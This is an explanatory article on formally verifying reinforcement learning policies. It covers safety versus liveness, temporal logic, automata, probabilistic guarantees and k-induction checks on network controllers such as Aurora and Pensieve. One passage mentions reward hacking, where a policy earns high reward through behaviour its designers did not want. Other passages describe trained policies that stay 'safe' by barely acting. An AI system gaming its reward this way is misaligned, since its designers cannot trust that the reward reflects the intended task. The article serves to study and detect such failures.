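# Verifying more than safety in reinforcement learning: progress, fairness and performance, and what remains out of reach

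## What a reinforcement learning policy is and what can be asked of it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns how to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, observes what follows and receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, it shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that maps what the agent observes to an action or to probabilities of actions. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and people usually cannot tell by reading its weights how it will behave in a situation it has not met.

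Formal verification attempts to settle such questions by proof. Unlike testing, which samples some situations, it covers every situation in a possibly infinite set and aims to produce either a guarantee or a counterexample. Landers and Doryab (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification*, trace the interest in it to fields such as robotics and air traffic control, where high reward alone does not justify deploying a policy. Most of the resulting proofs concern things a policy must never do. Whether the policy also does its job, such as reaching the destination, serving everyone who is waiting, or performing as well as its makers claim, is a separate question that requires different mathematics.

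### A robot, a shelf and a dock

For example, a delivery robot moves around a floor divided into a three-by-three grid of cells. It starts in the bottom left corner, its dock is in the top right corner, and a shelf fills the middle cell. At each step the robot tries to move up, down, left or right. The move succeeds with probability 0.9; otherwise the wheels slip and the robot stays where it is. Arriving at the dock gives a reward of 1 and ends the job. Nothing else gives a reward.

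This is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states (here the cells), a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. A sensible policy for this floor is to go right along the bottom row and then up the right-hand column, which takes four moves.

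The return is the sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

g_t = r_{t+1} + γ r_{t+2} + γ² r_{t+3} + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a robot that never slips collects its reward on the fourth move, and its return from the start is 0.9³ = 0.729. The value function gives the expected return from each state s under a policy π, and it obeys a recursive equation named after Richard Bellman:

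v_π(s) = E_π[ r_{t+1} + γ v_π(s_{t+1}) | s_t = s ]

In the cell just below the dock, this becomes v = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × v, so v is about 0.989. The value is 0.880 one cell further back, then 0.784, and 0.697 at the start.

Because the value is an average, two quite different robots can have the same value. Suppose a second robot's wheels never slip, but it breaks down for good with probability 1/91 on each move. It completes all four moves with probability (90/91)⁴, or about 0.957, so its expected return is 0.957 × 0.729, or about 0.697, exactly the same as the first robot's. The first robot is only slow now and then, while the second fails to deliver about one time in 23. Someone who knows only the value cannot tell them apart, which is one reason to state requirements on behaviour directly.

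### One decision, the closed loop, and the algorithm behind them

The smallest thing to verify is a single decision of the network. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot with a laser range sensor, an obstacle directly ahead, and three actions: forward, left and right. Let X be the set of all sensor readings within a small error of the true one. For every reading in X, the network must score left or right above forward. A solver searches X for a counterexample, which is a reading that breaks this requirement. If it can show that none exists, the decision is correct throughout X. This check needs no model of the environment, so engineers can use general tools for verifying neural networks. The problem is still NP-hard, and exact methods can need time exponential in the size of the network.

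A correct decision in front of one obstacle does not determine where the robot ends up. Its actions affect what it sees next, so small errors can accumulate, and Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy can be robust at every step and still end in a collision. The second object of verification is therefore the closed loop, which consists of the policy and its environment. The requirement now covers all time steps, so that from every permitted starting state, and for every t ≥ 0, the state s_t is not a collision. Verifying this requires a model of how the environment responds and much more computation. The obvious approach is to chain together copies of the network, one per time step, and Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, name this unrolling as a main reason why network verifiers struggle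 with behaviour over time.

Finally there is the learning algorithm. Q-learning, a standard example, keeps an estimate q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. After each step, from s to s′ with reward r, it corrects the estimate:

q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_{a′} q(s′, a′) − q(s, a) ]

where α is the learning rate. A theorem about this rule covers a whole class of environments and every policy the rule might produce in them. It may promise the best policy in the limit of endless training, as *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) does for a broad family of long-term requirements. Or it may promise that after a stated number of samples the policy is, with a stated probability, within a stated distance of the best. The second kind is a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, and it is much more useful to someone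 who has to stop training on a particular day. Either way the conditions matter. The classical convergence proofs for Q-learning assume a table with one entry per state and action, and a neural network is not such a table.

### Safety and liveness

The standard way to sort requirements for the closed loop comes from work on concurrent programs. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states. If the program stops, its last state repeats forever, so once the robot finishes its job, it stays on the dock for the rest of the run. A property is a set of such sequences, and a system has the property if all its runs are in the set.

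A safety property rules out some bad thing, and every violation occurs at a definite point and cannot be repaired afterwards. Formally, P is a safety property if, for every run σ outside P, there is an i such that every continuation of σ_i, the first i states of σ, is also outside P. "The robot never enters the shelf cell" is a safety property because once the robot has entered that cell, nothing it does later can undo the violation. Freedom from deadlock is also a safety property, which surprises people who think of deadlock as a failure to do something.

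A liveness property requires something good to happen. P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states α has an infinite continuation β such that α followed by β is in P, so no finite sequence of states rules out success. "The robot eventually docks" is a liveness property. The definition lets β be any sequence of states, including one the robot could never produce. A robot with a seized axle will not dock, but we can't tell that from its past positions without knowing about the axle.

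Many requirements are neither. "Reach the dock without hitting anything" is the case that matters most in robotics, and it has the shape of what Alpern and Schneider call an until property: no collision until the robot docks, and the robot does dock. It splits into

- a safety part: the robot does not collide before it has docked;
- a liveness part: the robot eventually docks.

A robot that hits the shelf and then docks meets only the liveness part, while one that circles the free cells forever meets only the safety part. Mandal and colleagues use a slightly stricter version for spacecraft, the reach-while-avoid task, in which the spacecraft must keep avoiding unsafe states even after it reaches the goal.

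Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of runs can be split this way, as the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given a property P, let C be the smallest safety property that contains it, and let L consist of every run except those in C but not in P. The runs in both C and L are then exactly those in P. If L were not a liveness property, some finite beginning α would have no continuation in L, so all its continuations would lie in C but outside P. Removing from C every run that begins with α would then leave a smaller safety property that still contains P, which contradicts the choice of C. For the robot, this construction gives a weaker liveness part than the one above, namely "sooner or later the robot docks or collides", but the intersection is the same.

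Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, proved the theorem in a different way and checked their proof in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. The theorem is useful in practice because safety and liveness need different kinds of proof. To prove safety, one looks for an invariant, a set of states that includes the start and that the system never leaves. Proving liveness typically requires a quantity that keeps falling and cannot fall forever, such as the number of moves left to the dock.

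The definitions also determine what a log file can prove. If the robot docks, the log proves that this run met "eventually docks", but ten million steps without docking don't prove that the run violates it. Amjad and colleagues show that no finite log can confirm or refute "every request is eventually acknowledged", because any log could continue with every request being acknowledged or with one that is never answered.

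All this concerns requirements that each run meets or fails by itself. Expected return is not such a requirement, because it averages over runs. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (2023) proves a counterpart for properties that assign each run a number: any such property is the minimum of a safety part and a liveness part. The paper works through an example that combines a bound on the longest response time with the average response time.

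### Writing the requirement down

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is the usual language for requirements on runs. It starts from plain facts about a state, such as "hit" or "dock", joins them with "and", "or" and "not", and adds operators for time. Three patterns cover most of what a delivery robot needs:

- □ ¬hit: always, no collision.
- ◇ dock: eventually, the robot is at the dock.
- □◇ dock: infinitely often, the robot is at the dock. Read literally: at every moment, there is a visit to the dock now or later.

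The order of the operators matters. ◇□ dock means that from some moment on the robot stays at the dock for good, which is fine after a single delivery but useless during a shift. The binary operator U means "until", so "reach the dock without hitting anything" is written ¬hit U dock.

*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) combines the patterns in one formula for an office robot. The robot must visit two offices infinitely often, never be in the conference room while the room is busy, and visit the break room at least once. These requirements are awkward to express as a reward function, partly because the right next move depends on which office the robot visited last, and its position does not include that information.

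The missing memory can be supplied by an automaton, a small machine with finitely many internal states that runs beside the system and changes state based on the facts true at each step. For the two offices, Manganaris and colleagues need only three internal states. As the robot alternates between the offices, the automaton moves from the first state to the second, then to the third and back to the first. The robot meets the requirement exactly when the automaton returns to its first state infinitely often. An automaton with this kind of rule, where a run passes if it visits certain accepting states infinitely often, is called a Büchi automaton. Other types, such as Rabin and Streett automata, have more complex rules. Every LTL formula has an equivalent Büchi automaton, but some requirements that a Büchi automaton can express, such as "the robot is at the dock at every even-numbered step",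 have no LTL formula. Requirements that some Büchi automaton can express are called omega-regular.

The last step is to combine the MDP and the automaton into a product MDP. Each state of the product is a pair, the robot's cell and the automaton's internal state, and both are updated at every step. Whether a run satisfies the task now depends on which pairs recur. If the MDP is finite, then with probability one the run settles into a group of pairs that it keeps revisiting, and it satisfies the task if that group contains an accepting pair. Checking that something happens infinitely often therefore reduces to checking that the run eventually reaches such a group. The product is also used in training. Shao (2026) explains in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* that most methods that learn LTL tasks build the product first and then attach rewards to it.

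Marzari and colleagues warn that the product can be exponentially larger than the original system. Another problem is that some Büchi automata require choices that depend on later events, which a policy in a random environment cannot reliably predict. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) therefore uses a restricted type, the limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which under mild conditions gives correct answers about probabilities in an MDP.

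### Every run, almost every run, or enough of them

When outcomes depend on chance, "the robot eventually docks" is still ambiguous. Fixing the policy removes the choice of action and turns the MDP into a Markov chain, where only chance determines what happens next. The probability of any finite beginning of a run is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and these products determine the probability that a run satisfies a formula. A claim can then have any of three strengths.

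"On every run" allows no exceptions, however unlikely. The first robot, whose wheels can slip, does not meet this standard, because its wheels could slip at every step forever. "With probability one" allows exceptions if their total probability is zero. The chance of n slips in a row is 0.1ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows, so the first robot docks with probability one. The second robot, which can break down, docks with probability only 0.957, so the strongest kind of claim that holds for it is "with probability at least p", for example with p = 0.95. "With probability one" is often the natural claim for liveness, since in many random systems nothing stronger is true, but it sets no limit on how long the robot may take.

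Adding a threshold can also change the type of a requirement. *Probably Safe or Live* (Katoen, Song and Zhang, 2014) extends the definitions of safety and liveness from single runs to the whole branching tree of possible runs, with a probability on each branch. Under these definitions, "eventually b, with probability at least 0.5" is a liveness property, but "a until b, with probability at least 0.5" is neither safety nor liveness. For example, if the robot must dock without crashing first with probability at least 0.5, a 0.6 probability of crashing within the first two steps already rules that out. If the robot only delays docking, no finite part of the tree refutes the requirement. The type can also depend on whether the threshold is "at most" or "less than". "a until b, with probability at most 0.5" is a safety property, because any excess over 0.5 must appear within finitely many steps.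 With "less than 0.5" it is not, because the probability can reach 0.5 in the limit while staying below it at every finite depth.

### Loose talk of liveness

Papers on learned controllers do not always use the 1985 definitions. Mandal and colleagues define liveness as reaching a state with some desired feature on every infinite run. The original definition is broader and also covers requirements such as □◇ dock, but the difference is harmless because every property that meets the narrower definition also meets the original.

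*Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiong and Jagannathan, 2021) describes a liveness property that requires the system to keep changing, and gives the example of a robot whose speed should always be greater than a set value. This is actually a safety property, because the robot violates it as soon as its speed drops to that value, and nothing it does later can undo the violation. The paper also does not prove that the requirement holds. Training rewards each quantity for being above its threshold, while the verified part of the method concerns a separate safe region. A reader who took "liveness" literally would think the paper proves that the robot gets somewhere, but a robot can stay above the required speed while driving in circles. Deadlines cause the same confusion in a less obvious way, because "docks within 200 steps" sounds like a promise of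 progress but is a safety property by the definitions above.

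## Why a safety proof is not enough

If the delivery robot has a fifth action, "wait", and its policy picks that action in every cell, it never hits the shelf. The invariant that proves this contains only the starting cell, because the robot starts there and never leaves, and the cell is not the shelf. The useful policy, which goes along the bottom row and up the right-hand column, needs an invariant of five cells. Both proofs are correct, but neither shows that the expected return is 0 for the waiting policy and 0.697 for the useful one.

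Removing the "wait" action does not help. A policy can move right from the starting cell and left from the cell beside it, staying within two safe cells forever and delivering nothing. Any requirement that only lists states to avoid has this weakness if the robot starts outside those states and can stay outside them. For example, the office robot of Manganaris and colleagues could avoid the busy conference room by never leaving the storage room where it starts, but it would satisfy nothing else in its formula.

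People who work on concurrent programs have long known this problem. Their standard safety property is mutual exclusion, which means that no two processes are ever in their critical sections (the parts of the code that use a shared resource) at the same time. Lamport points out in *Session 9 Liveness* that an algorithm trivially satisfies this property if no process ever enters its critical section.

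Training can produce a robot that is safe but does almost nothing, much like a delivery robot that waits forever. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) trained simulated robots under the rule that no safety violation is acceptable, and compared their method, SB-TRPO, with ten existing ones. They measured the share of episodes without violations and the average reward, counting the reward as zero for any episode with a violation. On a hopping robot with a speed limit, SB-TRPO and the existing method C-TRPO both scored 1.0 for safety, but the average reward was 860 for SB-TRPO and 4.2 for C-TRPO. A reward that low suggests that the C-TRPO robot kept to the limit by hardly moving. The safety scores are measured frequencies, not proofs, but a formal proof that the C-TRPO robot respects the limit would be just as valid as one for the SB-TRPO robot.

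Wagner and colleagues explain how this happens with a small example. Entering a room earns a reward, but one of the two actions available inside can cause a violation. The best policy enters and takes the harmless action. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a widely used method, searches for a violation-free policy close to the current one. If there is none, it ignores reward and reduces violations as fast as it can. As long as the policy sometimes takes the wrong action inside, entering more often causes more violations, so CPO never raises the probability of entering. If the untrained policy enters half the time, its return can never exceed half the maximum.

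### When doing nothing does the damage

A robot that waits at its starting point is useless, but a drainage pump that never starts also lets the basement flood. It still satisfies both of the obvious safety requirements, because it never runs dry and never exceeds its pressure limit. An engineer could add a requirement that the water never rise above a certain mark. That is a safety property too, and it would catch the fault, but only if the model includes the water as well as the pump. A congestion controller, the program that sets how fast a computer sends data, can fail in a similar way, because it never overloads the network if it never raises its rate.

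Surfing Complexity's *A liveness example in TLA+* (2024) uses TLA+, a language for specifying systems, to describe an elevator with this kind of fault. The first version of the specification fixes the starting state and the permitted moves, but it allows the elevator to stop halfway between floors and stay there. Each move is legal, so no check on individual moves would find the fault. The missing requirement is ¬◇□ between, which means that the elevator never stays between floors forever.

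Sometimes a system keeps working but never serves one of its users. In Lamport's example, several processes share a semaphore, a variable that shows whether the critical section is free. Mutual exclusion holds, and whenever some process is waiting, some process eventually gets in. But the TLA+ model checker finds a run in which process 0 waits forever because another process takes the semaphore each time it becomes free. A job scheduler with this fault would keep its machines busy and its average throughput respectable while one customer's job never ran.

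### Where the verification effort has gone

The July 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues first lists three kinds of guarantee to verify: safety, robustness and reachability (for example, task completion). But its table of tools has no column for task completion. The only property columns are robustness, safety and enumeration, which means computing the regions of the state space where the policy chooses unsafe actions. Most of the tools also check only one decision at a time. Only three entries cover longer behaviour, and all three are marked under safety.

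The table probably makes the field look narrower than it is. One of the three is a 2019 method by Hasanbeig and colleagues, which bounds the probability that a system meets a requirement written in temporal logic. Such a requirement can say that something must eventually happen, but the table has no better place for the method than the safety column. The table is therefore better evidence of how specialists sort their tools than of what the tools can do.

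Verification work emphasises safety partly because checking behaviour over many steps takes so long. Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, checked policies for a small wheeled robot that uses laser sensors to steer towards a target. Queries about one step usually took seconds and queries about two steps took minutes, but queries about twelve steps usually took hours. The 9.6% of queries that hit the twelve-hour limit all covered twelve steps. The team wanted to verify that the robot makes progress towards its target, but that requirement is hard to state because the robot has no map. They instead checked that it does not turn on the spot forever.

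*Runtime Verification of Learning Properties for Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) notes that safety had taken priority in the literature, and proposes monitors for how well an agent has learned its environment, how far its policy is from the best one, and how long learning will take. It credits a 2017 technical report by Van Wesel and Goodloe with earlier techniques for checking the quality of learning. Its running example is a fictional police department that uses reinforcement learning to send a patrol car to the docks, the slums or the bus station each hour of the night. The department needs to know whether the car goes where the crime is and how many nights the system will take to learn that, rather than whether a collision is possible.

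### Do deadlines turn everything into safety?

A proof that a delivery will eventually arrive is little comfort to a customer who wants it today. Lamport asks why anyone should care that a program terminates if it might run for a billion years. *From Liveness to Promptness* similarly argues that designers tend to read "eventually" as "within k steps" for some unspecified k, and often cannot accept a liveness guarantee without such a bound. Adding the bound changes the type of requirement, because a promise to respond within a set time has many characteristics of safety, as Henzinger (1992) observes in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*. If every requirement that users care about has a deadline, safety verification seems to be enough.

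The classification is right, but the conclusion does not follow. The waiting robot violates "docks within 200 steps", and a proof that it never hits the shelf does not show this. Verification should cover more because someone should check that the policy does its job, whether or not that requirement counts as a safety property.

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) includes reaching the goal among the safety requirements for a simulated delivery vehicle. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy, uses one per step, and must reach its goal before the energy runs out with a probability of at least 0.6. It must also keep the probability of a collision to at most 0.1 and its time in hazardous zones to at most 20 steps. The vehicle reached its goal in 60.8% of 500 random trials and in 57.6% of 250 trials that started close to the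 obstacle. In the trials near the obstacle, it also spent too long in the hazardous zones but collided only 7.6% of the time, so it would have passed a safety case that covered only collisions. The 95% margin of error on 250 trials is about six percentage points, and neither delivery result settles whether the true rate is above 60%.

Liveness is still useful without a deadline. Lamport points out that a program that never terminates will not terminate within a billion years. Likewise, one counterexample to "eventually docks" refutes every deadline. A proof of "eventually docks" need not give a deadline, but it often does. For example, if the number of moves left starts at four and falls by at least one at each step, the robot docks within four steps. Checking a deadline directly takes more work because the model must include a step count. With a limit of 200 steps, nine cells become about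 1,800 combinations of cell and step count.

*From Liveness to Promptness* proposes a compromise, an operator called "prompt-eventually", which requires the waiting time to have some bound but doesn't specify it. This suits systems without randomness. But if the requirement must hold on every run, it is too strict for the robot whose wheels slip, because they could slip any number of times in a row. The robot still docks within six moves with probability 0.984 and within eight with probability 0.9996. For such a robot, the sensible claim combines a deadline with a probability, as Imrie and colleagues do.

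### Safety first, and then?

A better objection is that safety deserves priority because its violations cannot be undone. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that safety is more than another reward term, since a violation may be rare but catastrophic, and may be unacceptable even during training. Wagner and colleagues argue that where robots work near people, the only acceptable target is zero collisions. A team with time to prove only one property should usually prove safety.

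"Cannot be undone" can refer to the violation of a requirement or to the harm that results. Alpern and Schneider's definition of safety concerns only the violation, however much or little harm was done. An office robot that enters the conference room during a meeting has permanently violated its safety requirement, even if it only interrupted someone's sentence. A drainage pump that starts a day late satisfies the requirement "the pump eventually starts", although the basement is ruined.

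Safety is also easier to add to a finished policy than usefulness. Engineers can install a guard, a separate program that overrides unsafe actions while the robot runs. Amir and colleagues note that guards help prevent unwanted behaviour but are sometimes less suited to specifying what the agent should do instead. On the grid, a guard that blocks every move into the shelf makes any policy safe, but it doesn't make the waiting robot move. This is a reason to check for usefulness before deployment, when the team can still pick another policy.

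Safety and usefulness do compete during training. When Wagner and colleagues varied how strongly their method favours safety, the resulting policies traded reward for safety almost linearly. At their standard setting, a simulated car that had to reach a goal among hazards still violated the safety constraint in about a third of its episodes, which would be unacceptable near people. But proving that a finished policy reaches its goal does not make it less safe, so in verification the two aims compete only for time and computing power.

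### Leaving usefulness to the reward

The last objection is that training already makes a policy useful. On this view, a policy that earns a high reward must reach the goal, because the robot is rewarded for arriving, so verification can focus on the rare disasters that barely affect the average reward.

Amir and colleagues tested policies for which this argument should have worked well. At each step the reward was

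R_t = 3 (d_{t−1} − d_t) − 0.001

where d_t is the distance to the target, so the robot gained by getting closer and lost a little by taking time. It received a further +1 for arriving and −1 for a collision. The team trained policies with three standard algorithms and kept 780 that succeeded in at least 96% of training attempts. They then used a network verifier to search for three kinds of collision and three kinds of endless turning.

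All but two of the 780 policies violated at least one of the six properties. In 619 of them, the verifier found a situation in which the robot alternates between turning left and turning right forever. The policies are deterministic, so the same sensor reading always produces the same action. After one turn each way, the robot is back in its original position with the same reading, and the cycle repeats. In one simulated case, placing an obstacle 30 degrees to the robot's left changed the reading enough for it to escape and reach the target. Longer training did not reliably help, since some policies lost a property that they had satisfied earlier in training. Of the two policies that satisfied all six properties, one moved forward only when an obstacle was twice as far away as the other required, and that much caution can keep a robot from reaching a target near an obstacle.

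The verifier reports a violation if it finds even one bad situation, so these figures do not mean that 619 policies usually get stuck. They had succeeded at least 96% of the time in training. But the team confirmed on a physical robot that the flaws it had found were real, and a high average success rate does not help a user whose robot is turning left and right in a corridor. The reward itself may also be wrong. Manganaris and colleagues warn of reward hacking, where a policy earns a high reward through behaviour its designers did not want. Successful training on that reward would not reveal the problem.

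### What each kind of proof needs

The table applies each kind of property to the delivery robot.

| Kind of property | Example | What a proof needs |
|---|---|---|
| Single decision | With an obstacle close ahead, the policy never chooses "forward"; with a clear path to the dock, it never chooses "wait" | The network only |
| Safety over time | The robot never enters the shelf cell | The network and an environment model that includes every possible move |
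| Bounded liveness | The robot docks within 200 steps | The same, plus a step count; probabilities if the claim allows some failures |
| Liveness | The robot eventually docks | The network and an environment model; if the wheels can slip, also which outcomes have positive probability (in a finite model their exact size does not matter) |
| Recurrence | The robot returns to the dock again and again | The same as for liveness, over runs that never end |
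| Service to every user | Every customer who orders eventually gets a delivery | The same as for liveness, with the waiting customers in the model |
| Equal treatment | Exchanging two customers' names does not change how long either order takes | The network, an environment model and a comparison of several runs |
| Performance | The expected return from the start is at least 0.69 | The network and an environment model with probabilities, or bounds on them |
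| Correct learning | After a stated number of samples, the policy is within 0.05 of the best with probability 0.95 | The learning rule, assumptions about a whole class of environments, and probabilities over training runs |

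## Proving that a neural network policy keeps making progress

One way to prove that a policy keeps making progress is to show that it can never go k steps in a row without progress, for some fixed k. For a small neural network, a computer can check this automatically. Researchers at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and their collaborators developed the approach between 2019 and 2021 using policies that manage internet traffic, video streams and computing jobs.

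### The verification query

A verification query consists of a condition P on the input, the network N, and a condition Q on the output. Q is the negation of what the engineer wants. A solver searches for an input x that makes this formula true:

P(x) ∧ Q(N(x))

If the verifier finds an input x that meets P but violates the requirement, the query is satisfiable and x is a counterexample. If it proves that no such input exists, the query is unsatisfiable and the requirement holds for every input that meets P.

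For example, suppose a drainage pump has to run regularly, and its controller sees only a counter c that starts at 0. The controller is a network with two neurons:

N(c) = ReLU(c − 1) − 3 · ReLU(c − 2) − 0.5

ReLU(z), a standard building block of neural networks, is the larger of z and 0. The pump runs if the output is positive and waits otherwise. The output is −0.5 at counter values 0 and 1, and +0.5 at 2, so the pump waits twice and then runs. To check that it runs at 2, let P be "c = 2" and Q be "N(c) ≤ 0". The query is unsatisfiable because N(2) is 0.5.

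Verifying larger networks requires a solver such as Marabou, which most of the studies below use. Each ReLU is linear on either side of zero, so once the solver has fixed a side for every neuron, only linear arithmetic remains. The number of combinations of sides can double with each extra neuron, so these studies use small networks.

### Chaining copies of the network

To model k steps of the closed loop, the engineer links k copies of the network with constraints. Let T(x, x′) mean that the environment can move from state x to state x′ after the network's decision in x. For the pump, the counter under T resets to 0 if the pump runs and increases by 1 if it waits. Let I(x) mean that x is a permitted starting state, and G(x) that x is a good state, one in which the policy does what the engineer is waiting for.

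Kazak, Barrett and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems*, search for a policy that gets stuck with this query:

∃ x₁, …, x_k : I(x₁) ∧ T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(x_{k−1}, x_k) ∧ ¬G(x₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(x_k) ∧ (x_k = x_i for some i < k)

A solution is a run that starts in a permitted state, never reaches a good state, and returns to a state it has already visited. The run can then repeat this loop forever, which refutes liveness. The wheeled robots that turned left and right forever were in such a loop.

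This technique, called bounded model checking, finds violations but cannot prove their absence, because an unsatisfiable query only rules out loops that fit within k states. With infinitely many states, a run can even avoid the good states forever without repeating a state, as Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021) point out in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*.

Engineers rarely know T exactly, but they can define it to allow every possible transition and some impossible ones. An unsatisfiable query is then still a proof, but a counterexample may rely on an impossible transition.

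### Starting from any state

Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of RL-Driven Systems*, close the gap with a method called k-induction. For liveness, it drops the conditions about the starting state and the loop:

∃ x₁, …, x_k : T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(x_{k−1}, x_k) ∧ ¬G(x₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(x_k)

The sequence can now start in any state, including one that no real run reaches. If the query is unsatisfiable, every k consecutive states in a run include a good one. The good event therefore happens again and again, written □◇G in temporal logic.

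For the pump, the query is satisfiable at k = 2, because the pump waits when the counter is 0 and again when it is 1. The query is unsatisfiable at k = 3, because the counter reaches 2 within two steps, whether it starts at 0, 1 or 2, and the pump then runs. The pump therefore runs at least once in any three consecutive steps.

The solution at k = 2 shows only that two steps is too short a deadline, not that the pump gets stuck. Amir and colleagues' tool, whiRL 2.0, therefore alternates between bounded model checking and k-induction, trying both at k = 1, then at k = 2, and so on, until it finds a violation, finds a proof or runs out of time.

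A successful proof gives a deadline of k steps, which plain liveness does not require. Users will usually welcome the deadline, but the method therefore fails when progress is certain and no single k works for every case. Suppose a timer can count down from any whole number, and the controller acts when it reaches zero. The controller always acts eventually, but for every k, some starting value makes it wait longer than k steps. This cannot happen with finitely many states. If n of the states are not good, any sequence of n + 1 such states repeats one and contains a loop. If no such loop exists, the query becomes unsatisfiable by k = n + 1.

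Randomness causes a similar failure. T allows the delivery robot's wheels to slip but does not encode that a long series of slips is unlikely, so the query is satisfiable at every k.

### A state that waits forever

Suppose the pump's counter has two bits, so it can also hold the value 3, and waiting at 3 leaves it there. The network's output at 3 is 2 − 3 − 0.5 = −1.5, so the pump would wait forever. The sequence 3, 3, 3 and so on now satisfies the k-induction query at every k.

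A pump that starts at 0 never gets there, because the counter goes back to 0 after reaching 2. Bounded model checking from 0 finds no violation and k-induction fails to find a proof, so the two keep alternating until time runs out.

An invariant solves this. The engineer proposes c ≤ 2 and checks that the starting value satisfies it and that no step from a value of at most 2 leads to a value above 2. Here the steps are 0 to 1, 1 to 2, and 2 to 0. The engineer then adds c ≤ 2 as a condition on every state in the k-induction query, which again becomes unsatisfiable at k = 3. The proof applies to the real pump only if T includes every transition the pump can make. If a voltage spike can set the counter to 3, T is missing a transition and the pump can still get stuck.

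Finding the invariant is the hard part, and no algorithm can do it for every system. Amir and colleagues partly automate the search. The user chooses the form of a statement, such as "in these conditions the network never lowers the rate by b or more", and the tool uses binary search to find the smallest b for which it can prove the statement. They call the results invariants, but the two they report for their congestion controller are limits on single decisions. Unlike c ≤ 2, these limits do not describe a set of states that the system never leaves, so they would not exclude a state like 3.

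### The controller that never raises its rate

Kazak and colleagues first tried the approach on Custard, a congestion controller trained by reinforcement learning. They wanted to know whether Custard, as the only sender on a link, could stay forever at a rate far below the link's capacity. Their tool, Verily, searched for a history with a constant rate, constant delay and no losses after which Custard's neural network would leave the rate unchanged. It found none, and each query took about a minute. This rules out Custard staying at one rate forever in such conditions, but not moving up and down between two low rates.

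Eliyahu and colleagues next built whiRL, later known as whiRL 1.0, and applied it to a controller called Aurora. Aurora's network has one hidden layer of 48 neurons. Its inputs are three measurements for each of the last ten changes to the sending rate: whether delay is rising or falling, how delay compares with the lowest delay so far, and the ratio of data sent to data that arrives. A positive output raises the rate and a negative one lowers it.

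Consecutive inputs to Aurora overlap because each step replaces only the three oldest measurements with new ones. Five chained copies of the network therefore take 42 different numbers instead of 150, which makes the search much smaller. The liveness proofs count every input as a possible starting state, because a congestion controller should recover from any situation, so there are no unreachable states to exclude.

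One requirement was that Aurora should eventually raise its sending rate if the network is in excellent condition, with minimal delay and no losses. Within seconds, the solver found a counterexample at k = 2 in which Aurora keeps lowering its rate to the minimum and then stays there. The user would have a very slow connection despite the excellent network conditions.

The formal requirement is narrower than it sounds, because a state counts as bad only if all ten sets of measurements are excellent and the output is not positive. A single poor measurement therefore makes the next several states "good", whatever Aurora does. The counterexample is serious because Aurora fails even when conditions stay excellent.

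Later that year, Amir and colleagues reported proving, also at k = 2 and within seconds, that Aurora does eventually raise its rate in excellent conditions. The two results cannot both be true of the same network with the same thresholds, because the counterexample contains two consecutive states without an increase and the proof would rule out any such pair.

Amir and colleagues do not explain the difference. They say that whiRL 1.0 had been unable to verify the two requirements they proved. It had found no counterexample to a weaker requirement, that Aurora eventually changes its rate in either direction. The slides for a talk by Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also list "eventual change" and "eventual increase" separately. The proof may therefore concern eventual change, which a controller that keeps lowering its rate would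 satisfy. But the formal statement in the paper's appendix requires a positive output, so a different network or tighter thresholds could also explain the difference. Until someone reruns both queries, the counterexample is safer to rely on, because anyone with the network can check it by running the network on those inputs.

The requirement for poor conditions is that Aurora should eventually slow down if it keeps losing at least half of what it sends while delay stays low. whiRL 1.0 found a case in which Aurora held its rate despite heavy losses, so it does not always slow down at once. A search for a loop in which it never slows down found none up to k = 8, took hours at k = 7 and 8, and hit the 24-hour limit at k = 9. Amir and colleagues then used k-induction to prove the requirement for all infinite runs at k = 5, in about 4.5 hours. Aurora can therefore go at most four steps in a row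 without slowing down under these conditions.

More training would probably not have fixed the failures. Eliyahu and colleagues checked Aurora after each of seven training episodes. It met the same requirements after the first episode as after the last, and it never met the others. Amir and colleagues also trained several copies of Aurora, which failed in different ways despite earning similar average rewards. Some copies failed only when the highest past sending ratio (data sent per unit received) was at least twice the lowest, while the failures of others depended on how high the ratios were.

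### Video streams and computing jobs

Pensieve, a network with 384 neurons, chooses the resolution of the next few seconds of a video. One of its inputs is the number of pieces left to download, which falls at every step, so no state repeats and a search for loops would find nothing. Eliyahu and colleagues instead set a deadline that requires Pensieve to choose something better than the lowest resolution within k steps if every download is fast.

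For every k from 2 to 8, the solver found a video in which Pensieve picked the lowest resolution every time, even though the connection could have carried a higher one. Eliyahu and colleagues suspect that the reward, which heavily penalises pauses in playback, strongly discourages high resolution when downloads are slow but does too little to encourage it when they are fast. With slow downloads, the solver found no violation for the same values of k.

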